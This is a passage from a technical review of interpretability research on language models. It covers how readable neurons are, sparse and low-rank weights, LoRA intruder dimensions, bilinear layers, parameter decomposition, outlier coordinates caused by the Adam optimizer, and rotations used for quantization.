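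Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested these claims in more detail on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero on each pass through the model raised the loss by only 2.9%. Next, they traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later ones used its output, and grouped these small circuits into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all their causal effect. Finally, AI agents ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Using a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When a neuron was ablated, activations simulated from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

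The simulation result comes from a harder test than the 95% figure, since telling a passage about Colorado from random text is easy. But it covers only strong activations, and neither result shows that neurons are better units than other directions. Someone could also describe the texts that most activate a random direction in the same space. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines, which are the right comparison because neurons would not be special if random directions were readable too.

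*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. Each neuron adds a fixed vector multiplied by its activation. One neuron in a dense Llama model activates on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on another about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The prompts are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes "John" more likely. In the paper's samples, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Recalling a fact usually involved many neurons, although most represented related concepts.

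These neurons also have practical uses. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that selected neurons detect harmful text better than keyword search but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods.

### How many neurons a prediction needs

In the most detailed reply, inneratom-ai tested 23 models, 17 of them dense, and measured how many neurons each must keep for each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%, the figure from Tigges and colleagues. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so it needs many more of them. The other dense families showed the same pattern.

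| Dense models | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Tigges and colleagues' 92.2% figure leaves out the shared expert, which runs on every token and which they didn't prune. With the shared expert's neurons included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule. Ranking all the neurons together reduces this to 12%.

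Even if each neuron has a clear description, nobody can read 286,000 descriptions to explain one prediction. These totals cover everything that affects the prediction, though, and a circuit for a narrow choice, such as which quotation mark closes a string, could be far smaller. In another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) questions the choice of text and asks for tests on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt, since explanations matter most when a model behaves unexpectedly.

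Even if individual neurons were readable, features could still be in superposition in the residual stream. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, all writing to a residual stream only thousands of coordinates wide. Their output vectors can't all be orthogonal, so features must overlap there unless many neurons write the same thing.

### What sparse weights would still add

If Cammarata is right, readable neurons are a poor reason to use sparse weights, which take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones. Researchers could study the neurons of the dense models that people use, without a bridge from a sparse model.

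Sparse weights would still shorten the list of connections. A neuron in Gao and colleagues' models has a few dozen connections, some with meanings that hold across the training text. A neuron in a dense model can have thousands, and a clear description of the neuron doesn't explain those weights. In Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's test of single weights, a sparse model's weights passed several times as often as those of a dense model trained on the same stories. The evidence for readable neurons doesn't contradict that difference.

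That advantage would shrink if researchers could find short, faithful circuits in dense models by ignoring weak activations. inneratom-ai credits the research group Transluce with showing in November 2025 that circuits built from neurons can be both sparse and faithful. Such circuits depend on the input, whereas a zero weight rules out a direct connection on every input. A zero weight can therefore support safety claims such as "this neuron can never directly influence that one", which tests on a sample of texts can't establish.

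The size of any readability gap is also uncertain. Korznikov and colleagues' descriptions of dense neurons did only slightly better than guessing, but their models were small. Tigges and colleagues used a far larger model, agents that could run experiments, and an easier comparison with random text, any of which could explain their 95% result. Running their tests on a weight-sparse model and a dense one with the same loss would show how much the zero weights improve readability.

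## Low-rank weights in language models

Every transformer contains low-rank maps, even with unconstrained weights, because each attention head reads and writes through a narrow projection. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with a 256-coordinate residual stream and attention heads 64 coordinates wide. Each head compresses the 256 numbers at one position in the text to 64, moves them to another position and expands them back to 256. The product of the two projections is a 256 × 256 matrix of rank at most 64, so the head discards at least 192 of the 256 dimensions.

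The residual stream is a bottleneck too. This model has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, and its most direct path from the current token to the next is an embedding matrix followed by an output matrix. Their product is a table of 16.8 million token-to-token weights, but it has rank at most 256, and only 2.1 million trained numbers determine it.

### Virtual weights and interference

Each entry in that table is a virtual weight, the direct effect of one feature on another through a shared channel. It equals the dot product of the direction the first feature writes and the direction the second reads. If the channel has fewer dimensions than there are features, training can't set every virtual weight independently.

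The triangle of three features in two dimensions is a small example. Each feature should reproduce itself without affecting the others, but WᵀW has −0.5 in all six off-diagonal positions. These are interference weights, connections with no useful function, and they halve the output of each feature when two are active together. Deleting one would only help, but it can't be deleted alone because the same entries of W also determine the useful weights.

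Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied this effect in networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions. They propose two ways to define interference weights, either by comparing each virtual weight with the ideal value it would have without the bottleneck, or by removing the weight and checking whether the loss rises. The useful weights were consistent across two training runs, but the interference weights were not.

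Separating useful weights from interfering ones gets harder when the network computes something more complicated than a copy of its input. In a network that represented 128 features in 16 dimensions and learned a random sparse function, the two kinds of weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small ones didn't separate them. Olah and colleagues call the note very preliminary. They suspect safety researchers can mostly ignore interference weights, but they aren't convinced.

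Turner and colleagues looked for interference weights in their trained transformer. They first replaced the feedforward layer with a transcoder, a network that imitates the layer's output using sparse features. They then wrote out the virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs. This turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights.

In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" points to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse.

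Turner and colleagues sorted the weights by measuring how much each one changes the model's predictions (its effectiveness) and whether removing it raises the loss (its helpfulness). The "utions" weight is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". Ranking by effectiveness moves it far down the list and puts "E" second, behind "T". Size can still be informative. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights point to parts of Chinese characters and are helpful.

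Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01, from a training loss of about 3.3, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But the remaining 15% is still about 50 million of the original 331 million virtual weights, for a model with 2.9 million parameters. Nearly half of a random sample of weights were helpful on average. Keeping only the most helpful 2.4% might preserve 90% of the total benefit, but that is still about 8 million weights, and measuring the helpfulness of every weight takes a lot of computation even in a model this small. Turner and colleagues conclude that better filtering won't be enough and that researchers need a different set of features.

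The experiment shows that a trained transformer has large, harmful virtual weights. It gives less direct evidence that the narrow channel causes them, because all the measurements come from one width. The loss was also still falling when training stopped, so longer training might have removed some of the harmful weights. Training the same model at several widths would help separate the effect of the narrow channel from the effect of stopping early.

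Sparse weights avoid part of this problem. In Gao and colleagues' sparse models, two neurons that share no residual channel have a virtual weight of exactly zero.

### Fine-tuning with one direction per matrix

LoRA makes only the fine-tuning update low-rank. At rank 1, the update to each matrix passes through a single number, so researchers can study which inputs change that number. This is harder at higher ranks, where the update passes through several numbers that can be mixed arbitrarily without changing the update itself.

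Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, trained a rank-1 adapter for Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. They adapted seven matrices in each of the model's 64 layers, which gives 448 numbers for each token. The adapter has less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model. The table compares it with fine-tuning all the weights.

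| Benchmark | Original | Rank-1 LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The AIME scores correspond to 7, 15 and 18 correct answers out of 30, so the 73% compares a gain of 8 problems with a gain of 11. Even so, a very small change recovered most of the improvement on all three tests.

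The individual directions were no easier to interpret than ordinary neurons. A language model reviewed the texts that activated each direction most and classified 22% of the directions as cleanly monosemantic, roughly the same rate as for neurons in the original model. Ward and colleagues then trained an SAE on all 448 numbers together. Of its roughly 2,000 features, 62% were cleanly monosemantic, and another 22% were broad but consistent. So a rank-1 constraint doesn't stop several features from sharing a direction. It gives researchers a small set of directions to examine, but they still need a tool such as an SAE to interpret them.

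The adapter's directions responded to mathematical symbols, answers and the language of reasoning more often than neurons did. One consistently responded to the word "Wait", which reasoning models often write before reconsidering a step. Removing all the attention adapters lowered benchmark scores but left them above the original model's. Removing all the feedforward adapters lowered scores much more, and on one benchmark the model did worse than the original.

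These ablations show that the adapter's parts matter in combination, but the evidence about individual directions is weaker. Ward and colleagues tried to steer the model by adding single directions to its activations. They needed more than 50 times the normal strength to see a noticeable effect, and the model then tended to backtrack and write "Wait" regardless of which behaviour they were trying to produce. They consider the result inconclusive.

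### New directions in the fine-tuned weights

A low-rank change can also be visible in the weight matrix itself. The singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) compared these singular directions before and after fine-tuning. They found that LoRA often added strong new directions that resembled none of the original ones, while full fine-tuning almost never did. They call these new directions intruder dimensions.

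A new direction can point far from every original direction even though the originals span the whole space. In 1,024 dimensions, a vector spread evenly over all the original directions has a cosine similarity of only 0.03 with each.

In the language model LLaMA2-7B, intruders appeared at ranks up to 256 but disappeared at rank 2,048 in a model fine-tuned on mathematics. Even very high ranks produced intruders when the update's scale was set differently.

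Intruders also affected behaviour. In one rank-256 model, Shuttleworth and colleagues reduced the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its strength. This undid a third of the forgetting (the loss of ability on text like the original training data) and lowered accuracy on the new task by only 0.1%. Weakening original directions of similar strength made forgetting worse. Models trained with LoRA still usually forgot less than fully fine-tuned ones, except at high learning rates or after training on several tasks in sequence.

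*The Intruder Threshold* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) explains when intruders appear. A weak update mostly tilts or stretches the existing singular directions. Once the update's strongest component passes a threshold calculated from the original matrix, that component becomes a strong singular direction of its own. In the two models tested, full fine-tuning spread its changes over roughly 350 to 390 directions, so its strongest component was 100 to 200 times smaller than the threshold. LoRA, by contrast, has to concentrate its change in a few directions.

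Their formula predicted the threshold to within a factor of two for 82% of the matrices tested. Assigning each adapter's measured median threshold to all of its matrices does equally well, but the formula needs no such measurement. The formula was also good at predicting which matrices would contain intruders in the finished model.

With rank-256 adapters trained in the same way, the share of matrices with intruders was 0% in OLMo-2, 8 to 17% in Qwen and Llama, and 91% in Mistral. Halving Mistral's learning rate reduced its share to 27%. A low-rank update therefore makes intruders possible, but the strength of the update and the original weights determine whether they appear.

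Other work also suggests that the nominal rank matters less than the geometry of the update. In *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026), changing the rank from 1 to 32 barely affected forgetting when the tasks used nearly orthogonal directions, because the training signal was close to rank 1. On real benchmarks the effect was small but not zero. *VeFA* (2025) questions how to count intruders and defines them by comparing whole subspaces instead of individual singular vectors.

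Intruders are useful for interpretability because researchers can find them from the weights alone, without choosing any input text. But these experiments measure how intruders affect forgetting, not which features they represent.

### Can a dictionary for the original model read an adapter?

If fine-tuning adds new directions, an SAE trained on the original model may have no features for them. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (K, 2026) tested this on Gemma-2-9B with adapters of rank 4, 8, 16 and 32 on the attention matrices. K subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and gave the difference to existing SAEs for the original model.

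The SAEs failed at every rank and all six layers tested, with relative errors from 1.13 to 2.46. An SAE that always output zero would score 1. New SAEs trained on the differences had errors of 0.34 to 0.65 on fresh text. K warns that safety audits using the original model's SAEs could miss what an adapter does.

However, the test is harsher than an audit would be. Suppose fine-tuning reduces a feature's strength from 5 to 4. An SAE with the right feature could represent both values correctly but not their difference, −1, because SAE features can't have negative activations. A fairer test would run the SAE on each model's activations separately and compare the results.

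K also reports that features in the new SAEs had an average cosine similarity of 0.071 with their closest match among the original features. K takes the expected value for random directions to be about zero, but the best match among 16,384 random directions in a space this large would score about 0.067. The new features therefore resemble the original ones about as little as random directions would. This could mean the adapter uses new features, or that the new SAEs learned unreliable ones. K didn't compare two SAEs trained on the original model. In Borobia and colleagues' pruning study, such pairs had very little in common.

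The fine-tuned models gave the same answers as the original on K's test prompts, so the experiment can't connect the new features to any change in behaviour. It also lacks a comparison with full fine-tuning, so it can't rule out that the SAEs would have failed just as badly on changes of any rank.

### Training at low rank and truncating later

Training a low-rank matrix, as LoRA does, can give very different results from truncating a dense matrix to the same rank after training.

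Suppose the trained matrix is [3 0; 0 1], but its inputs always have the form (0, t). Truncating it to rank 1 gives [3 0; 0 0]. The truncated matrix keeps 90% of the sum of squared weights but outputs zero for every input that occurs. Training at rank 1 on the same inputs could give [0 0; 0 1], which makes no errors.

*Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in lenses for the smallest GPT-2 model. A lens is a linear map trained to predict a model's final output from its intermediate activations. It starts as the identity, and training adds either an unrestricted matrix or a low-rank one. The researchers scored the lenses by KL divergence, which is zero when the lens's predicted probabilities match the model's.

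| Lens at the final layer | Increase in KL divergence over the unrestricted lens |
|---|---|
| Trained at rank 64 | within 7% |
| Unrestricted, then truncated to rank 64 | 54% |
| Unrestricted, then projected onto 64 random dimensions | more than tenfold |

The 7% gap is smaller than the variation between three training runs of the unrestricted lens, which scored from 0.039 to 0.049, but the 54% gap is clearly larger. The unrestricted lens hadn't learned a low-rank solution that truncation could recover, since the best rank-64 approximation of its learned change kept only 59% of the sum of squared entries. Training at rank 64 produced a different matrix that works about equally well on the activations that actually occur.

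A lens is a tool for reading a model, not part of it, so this result only suggests what happens to a model's own weights. It still gives two reasons for caution. Truncating a dense matrix keeps its largest directions, but the model may depend on smaller ones. A model trained at low rank may also use different directions from a dense model with similar outputs, so an explanation of one may not apply to the other. A good way to test this would be to compare the features and circuits of the low-rank transformers that Wei and colleagues trained from scratch with those of dense models that have the same loss.

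### Bilinear layers

Some weights have simple low-rank structure that nobody imposed. *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) studies layers that compute (Wx)⊙(Vx), the entry-by-entry product of two linear maps, followed by another linear map. Many current language models use a similar layer that also applies a nonlinear function to one of the two factors. Models trained without that function reached the same loss for equal training time and a slightly worse loss for equal data.

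Without it, the layer's output in any chosen direction is a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs. A symmetric matrix Q holds the weights, and its eigenvectors vᵢ and eigenvalues λᵢ give

output = Σ λᵢ(vᵢ·x)².

If only a few eigenvalues are large, a few directions account for most of the output. Unlike the factors of a general low-rank matrix, these directions are unique up to sign as long as the eigenvalues differ.

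For example, suppose the output should be x₁x₂, where x₁ represents a negation such as "not" and x₂ an expectation of negative words. Then

x₁x₂ = 0.25(x₁ + x₂)² − 0.25(x₁ − x₂)².

The two terms cancel if only one input is 1, and the output is 1 if both are. Pearce and colleagues found a circuit of this kind in a six-layer model trained on simple stories. After a negation, the circuit raises the scores of positive words such as "good". Its matrix has two large eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. Predictions from their two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.76 with the output feature's activation when the feature was active.

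In this example, each eigenvector responds to both the negation and the sentiment, so neither is monosemantic, and their meaning is clear only when they are considered together. Another limitation is that eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix have to be orthogonal, while features need not be.

The pattern extends beyond this circuit. Across three language models, two eigenvectors were enough to predict most SAE features with a correlation above 0.75 when those features were active. A correlation of 0.75 still leaves about 44% of the variance unexplained. The method also must start from a meaningful output direction, which in deeper models usually has to come from an SAE.

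### Splitting ordinary weights into rank-1 parts

Parameter decomposition looks for simple structure in ordinary weights without changing the architecture. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, split a network's parameters into components that sum to the original parameters. Each component should be as simple as possible, and the network should need only a few of them for any one input. That method took a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings, so Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, developed a more scalable version.

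In later versions of parameter decomposition, each component is a rank-1 matrix, which reads from one direction and writes to another. The singular value decomposition also produces rank-1 pieces, but they have to be orthogonal, and there can't be more of them than the matrix's rank. Parameter decomposition has neither restriction, so it can in principle separate computations that share dimensions.

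The princess circuit came from a decomposition of this kind. Bushnaq and colleagues split the 24 attention and feedforward matrices of a four-layer model into 38,912 possible components. About 10,000 ended up in use, with an average of 205 needed per token. The full matrices can have high rank, but only a much smaller part of them matters for any one token. According to a comment on their announcement, the method would have trouble separating several circuits in the same layer if the model used all of them on every token.

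Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, compared that method with their own in a harder test, using one matrix from each of three larger models. They showed a language model four texts that activated one component and a fifth that activated a different component, then asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

| Model | Bushnaq and colleagues' method | Cao and colleagues' method |
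|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 37% | 68% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20% | 62% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 22% | 57% |

Cao and colleagues tie each rank-1 component to one activation feature, similar to an SAE feature, and the component operates only when that feature is active. They train the components to reproduce the output of the matrix they come from, whereas the earlier method relies partly on the model's final output. In the Qwen matrix, deleting components chosen for their effect on one feature concentrated the change on that feature 6.7 times as strongly as deleting random components did. For the earlier method, the ratio was 0.9, slightly worse than random.

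The comparison may favour the new method, because Cao and colleagues ran the earlier one on single matrices, while Bushnaq and colleagues had used it on a whole model. The new method's components have to reproduce a matrix's outputs on sample text but, unlike the earlier method's, don't have to add up to the matrix, so they may not describe what the weights would do on unusual inputs. The new method also omits the ablation training that Bushnaq and colleagues considered important for finding faithful circuits. Cao and colleagues did confirm one mechanism in GPT-2 by editing the weights. Deleting two components from one attention head largely removed the attention pattern that a known circuit depends on to help the model avoid repeating a name that has already appeared twice.

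## Rotations and diagonal scaling in trained transformers

We can rotate the residual stream of a transformer as freely as the inside of a low-rank bottleneck. If we change the stream from x to Rx, where R is orthogonal, we replace each matrix W that reads from it with WRᵀ and each matrix V that writes to it with RV. Every layer then receives WRᵀRx = Wx, as before.

Normalisation still allows this rotation because, as with Bird's activation functions, dividing a vector by its length gives the same result whether the rotation comes before or after. Many transformers also multiply each normalised coordinate by its own learned scale, which is equivalent to applying a diagonal weight matrix. Rotating before this scaling would change the result, so *QuaRot* first merges the scales into the next layer's weights. In theory, then, no residual coordinate should differ systematically from any other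 direction.

### Outlier coordinates

Tim Dettmers found that some residual coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other coordinate. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) investigates the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual coordinates. In a typical layer of this model, 20 to 60 coordinates exceeded an absolute value of 6 somewhere in the test text.

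They measured the effect with kurtosis. If features point in random directions relative to the axes, the coordinates of one activation vector should look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. If 1,279 coordinates are normally distributed with variance 1 and a single outlier equals 20, the kurtosis is about 74. A rotation that spreads the outlier evenly would add or subtract only about 0.56 at each coordinate and return the kurtosis to about 3.

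The trained model's activations had a kurtosis far above 3, and randomly rotating them brought it almost exactly to 3. High kurtosis therefore shows that the original axes are special. A kurtosis of 3 is weaker evidence that the axes are not special, because features with normally distributed strengths would also give that value.

Elhage and colleagues then tested two possible causes of the outliers. Layer normalisation usually subtracts the mean of the coordinates and gives each coordinate its own scale, so it depends on the axes. They replaced it with a version that has one shared scale and doesn't subtract the mean. The model performed equally well, and the outliers were, if anything, slightly worse.

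Numerical precision was the other possible explanation, but rotating the finished model raised its loss by far less than the usual variation between training runs. Precision could have mattered because computers lose accuracy when they add numbers of very different sizes, so a model might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates.

They also inserted fixed random rotations during training. In one model, every layer used the same rotation to read from and write to the stream. In another, each read and write had its own. Both models performed as well as the original and had a kurtosis of about 3 in the stream. In the model with the shared rotation, however, the outliers reappeared in the coordinates the layers used for their own computation. Only small traces of them appeared in the other model, where the layers had no coordinates in common.

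This suggests that outliers build up when many layers store their weights in the same coordinates, and that the model doesn't need them. Elhage and colleagues provisionally attributed the outliers to the Adam optimizer, the strongest remaining axis-dependent influence they knew of.

### How Adam depends on the axes

Adam divides the update for each weight by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. On the first step, this reduces every gradient to its sign. If the gradient for two weights is (4, 1), plain gradient descent (SGD) moves them in the direction (−4, −1), while Adam's first step moves them in the direction (−1, −1).

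If we describe the same two weights in coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (2.12, 3.54). Adam again takes a step of (−1, −1), but in the original coordinates this is (−1.41, 0), so Adam now changes only the first weight, although neither the network nor the data has changed. SGD moves the original weights in the direction (−4, −1) whichever coordinates we use.

In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) use this difference to remove the outliers. Their optimizer, OrthoAdam, multiplies each gradient by a fixed random orthogonal matrix, applies Adam's scaling in the rotated coordinates and rotates the update back. In the example, OrthoAdam with a 45-degree rotation would take the step (−1.41, 0).

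The first experiments compared existing optimizers on a model with 130 million parameters. Kurtosis was 140 with Adam, 5.0 with SGD and momentum, and 3.2 with SGD alone. The SGD models needed eight times as much training as the Adam model. SGD alone still gave worse predictions than Adam, but SGD with momentum gave slightly better ones, so the low kurtosis wasn't just a sign of a poorly trained model. OrthoAdam reached a kurtosis of 3.0 with predictions about as good as Adam's and no extra training steps.

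Those models also used a modified attention function. The standard function, softmax, forces each head's attention to add up to 1, and heads with nothing useful to read tend to put their attention on the first token. Kaul and colleagues' version, softmax-1, lets a head attend to almost nothing. They tested the two changes separately in longer training runs at the same model size.

| Optimizer | Attention function | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens |
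|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | softmax | 515 | 142 |
| Adam | softmax-1 | 175 | 144 |
| OrthoAdam | softmax | 446 | 20 |
| OrthoAdam | softmax-1 | 10 | 7 |

The optimizer accounts for nearly all of the reduction in kurtosis for most tokens, but the first token needs both changes. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, using both reduced kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1 at the first token and from 352 to 3.0 elsewhere, with no loss in prediction quality.

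He, Noci and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* using SOAP, an optimizer that applies Adam's scaling in rotated coordinates derived from the gradients. Their version of kurtosis first averages each coordinate's strength over many tokens, so its minimum is 1. It fell from 61.4 with AdamW to 5.1 with SOAP. Architecture also mattered, since replacing the normalisation layers with other ways of stabilising training lowered the AdamW figure to 12.0. Combining that design with SOAP gave 1.2.

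Adam's scaling explains why the axes matter, but not why a few coordinates grow so large. Kaul et al. found that the largest weights in their models acted on the outlier coordinates, so those weights must have received unusually large updates. He et al. found that lower learning rates and weaker per-weight scaling both reduce outliers, but neither study's findings predict which coordinates will grow.

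### The source is the optimizer

These special axes come from the optimizer, not from a weight parameterization. The main weight matrices are ordinary dense ones whether the model is trained with Adam, SGD or OrthoAdam. Sparse weights are different because the limit on nonzero entries rules out most rotations with any optimizer.

The optimizer's bias remains visible in the trained weights. In *S2D* (Chavan, Lele and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuning an Adam-trained vision model with another optimizer, Muon, left large outliers in place. The paper traces extreme activations to the directions that a weight matrix amplifies most. The top three such directions accounted for 19% of the largest activation in one layer of CLIP, an early image-and-text model, and 99% in the same layer of SigLIP2, which was trained more extensively. The models also differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate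 the effect of longer training.

A coordinate can also be an outlier without being a readable feature. Kaul and colleagues observed that the same coordinates are large whatever the input, and suspect that they don't represent anything meaningful about it. Suppose coordinate 7 equals 50 plus a small mixture of a hundred features on every token. This coordinate would greatly raise the kurtosis, but someone reading it would learn almost nothing about the text. The other coordinates could be just as mixed. High kurtosis shows that the axes are special in some way, but researchers still have to test whether individual coordinates represent single features.

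Researchers can also look for special directions that don't depend on the coordinates. In a LessWrong post about a 2026 preprint, Guda uses a direction based on the output weights for the token that the model predicts. If we rotate the stream and its weights, this direction rotates with them. It lies 84 to 87 degrees from the directions in which activations vary most. Such large angles are not very surprising, because random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions are typically about 89 degrees apart.

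Guda then removed the predicted token's direction and scrambled a few of the highest-variance directions that remained. The generated text changed after about one token on average, compared with 23 when Guda scrambled random directions. However, high-variance directions carry much more of the activation, so scrambling them disturbs it more. The experiment shows that those directions matter but gives little evidence that the predicted token's direction organises them.

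### Rotating a model to compress it

Engineers care about outliers because of quantization, which stores numbers with only a few bits. A simple 4-bit scheme divides the largest absolute value by 7 and rounds every number to the nearest multiple of the result. For the activations (70, 3, −2, 4), the step size is 10, and rounding gives (70, 0, 0, 0), which keeps the outlier but loses the other three values.

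Multiplying the vector by a 4 × 4 Hadamard matrix, scaled to be orthogonal, gives (37.5, 30.5, 35.5, 36.5). The step size is now about 5.4. Rounding these numbers and rotating back gives roughly (72.3, 2.7, −2.7, 2.7). The rotation makes the outlier slightly less accurate but partly recovers the other values, and the total squared error falls from 29 to about 8.

QuaRot applies this idea to whole language models. It merges a Hadamard rotation of the residual stream into the weights, so the rotation takes no extra computation when the model runs. It also adds some rotations inside the attention and feedforward blocks that do have to be computed on each run. With 4-bit weights and activations, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 kept 99% of its accuracy on standard benchmarks.

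*SpinQuant* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports kurtosis above 200 in many layers of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and about 3 in every layer after a random rotation. The choice of rotation doesn't change the unrounded model's function, but across 100 random rotations, the accuracy of the 4-bit model varied by up to 13 percentage points. Hadamard rotations usually did better than other random ones, though their accuracy still varied by up to 6 points. *DFRot* (2024) attributes the Hadamard advantage to rare tokens with enormous activations, because the advantage disappeared when those tokens stayed at 16-bit precision.

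Liu and colleagues therefore train the rotation to minimise the loss after rounding, while keeping the model's original weights frozen. This brought the 4-bit model's accuracy within 2.9 points of the original's. The resulting axes are optimised for storing numbers in few bits, and nothing in the procedure aligns them with features.

### What a rotation does to interpretability tools

Rotating a model changes some readings but not others. The table follows from the algebra and ignores rounding.

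| Reading | After rotating the stream and its weights |
|---|---|
| One residual coordinate | a mixture of the old coordinates |
| A feedforward neuron's activation | unchanged |
| A neuron's input and output weights | rotated |
| Attention between two tokens | unchanged |
| SAE feature activations | unchanged if the SAE is rotated too |
| Angles between feature directions | unchanged |

Rotations affect the coordinates of the residual stream most. In Gao and colleagues' sparse model, channel 1249 tracks how deeply brackets are nested. A Hadamard rotation would spread that value over all 2,048 channels and mix it with everything else in the stream. It would also fill in most of the zeros in the surrounding weights, so the short lists of connections would disappear even though the model's predictions would stay the same.

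Feedforward neurons keep their meaning because the nonlinear function receives the same inputs as in the original model. QuaRot applies its extra feedforward rotation after that function, just before the block's last matrix. Recording the neurons before this rotation gives the usual activations, while recording the input to the last matrix gives mixtures of neurons.

An SAE trained on a model still works after the model is rotated if its directions are rotated the same way. Suppose a feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and the activation is (3, 4), so the readout is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. A 90-degree rotation turns the direction into (−0.8, 0.6) and the activation into (−4, 3), and the readout is still 5. The old direction would give 0 on the rotated activation. The original SAE would therefore fail on the rotated model if its directions were left unchanged, even though both models represent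 the same features.

An explanation that depends on residual coordinates can therefore be true of one copy of a model and false of another that behaves identically. Explanations based on neurons or feature directions don't have this problem.

### Training a rotation to match concepts

A rotation can also make axes easier to interpret if it is trained to do so. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, replace one normalisation layer of an image classifier with a two-step layer. The first step whitens the activations by centring them on zero, giving every coordinate the same variance and removing correlations between coordinates. Whitened activations stay whitened under any rotation, so the second step can multiply them by an orthogonal matrix Q.

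Training adjusts Q to align each named concept, such as "airplane" or "bed", with its own axis. The researchers collect example images of each concept. Every 20 batches, the program updates Q to raise the average value of each concept's images on that concept's axis. Each update keeps Q exactly orthogonal. Between updates, the rest of the network trains on its usual task.

Existing classifiers needed only one further pass through the training data, and their accuracy on scene recognition stayed within one percentage point of the original for all four architectures. When the layer was near the end of the network, the images with the highest values on the airplane axis showed airplanes. When it was near the beginning, the highest-ranked images showed white or grey objects on blue backgrounds, and a blue bed ranked higher on the airplane axis than on the bed axis. So even when an axis has a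 clear label, the network may represent only a crude version of the concept.

Chen and colleagues also compared the similarity of activations for images of different concepts with the similarity for images of the same concept. The ratio of the first to the second averaged 0.35 with the new layer and 0.94 in a standard network. This improvement must come from whitening and the additional training, not directly from Q, because a rotation doesn't change angles. Q aligns the separated concepts with axes.

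This is direct evidence that an orthogonal weight matrix can help with the alignment test, but the alignment comes mostly from the labelled examples, since any rotation satisfies the orthogonality constraint. The method also gives meaning only to the axes that researchers choose, seven in the similarity experiment, and the other axes may still contain information about a concept.

*Concept-Attention Whitening for Interpretable Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (2024) adapts the method to medical images. It estimates which parts of an image show a concept, then uses only those parts to adjust the orthogonal matrix. This should help when a diagnostic sign covers a small area of the image, because the surrounding skin would otherwise also influence the axis.

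### Orthogonal updates and what they teach

Muon, the optimizer that Chavan and colleagues tried for fine-tuning, makes the updates orthogonal instead of the weights. It takes the gradient of a weight matrix, keeps its singular directions and sets all its nonzero singular values to 1. For example, the gradient [3 0; 0 1] becomes [1 0; 0 1]. Adding these updates doesn't keep the weights orthogonal. The matrices [1 0; 0 1] and [1 0; 0 −1] are both orthogonal, but their sum is [2 0; 0 0], whose output doesn't depend on the second input.

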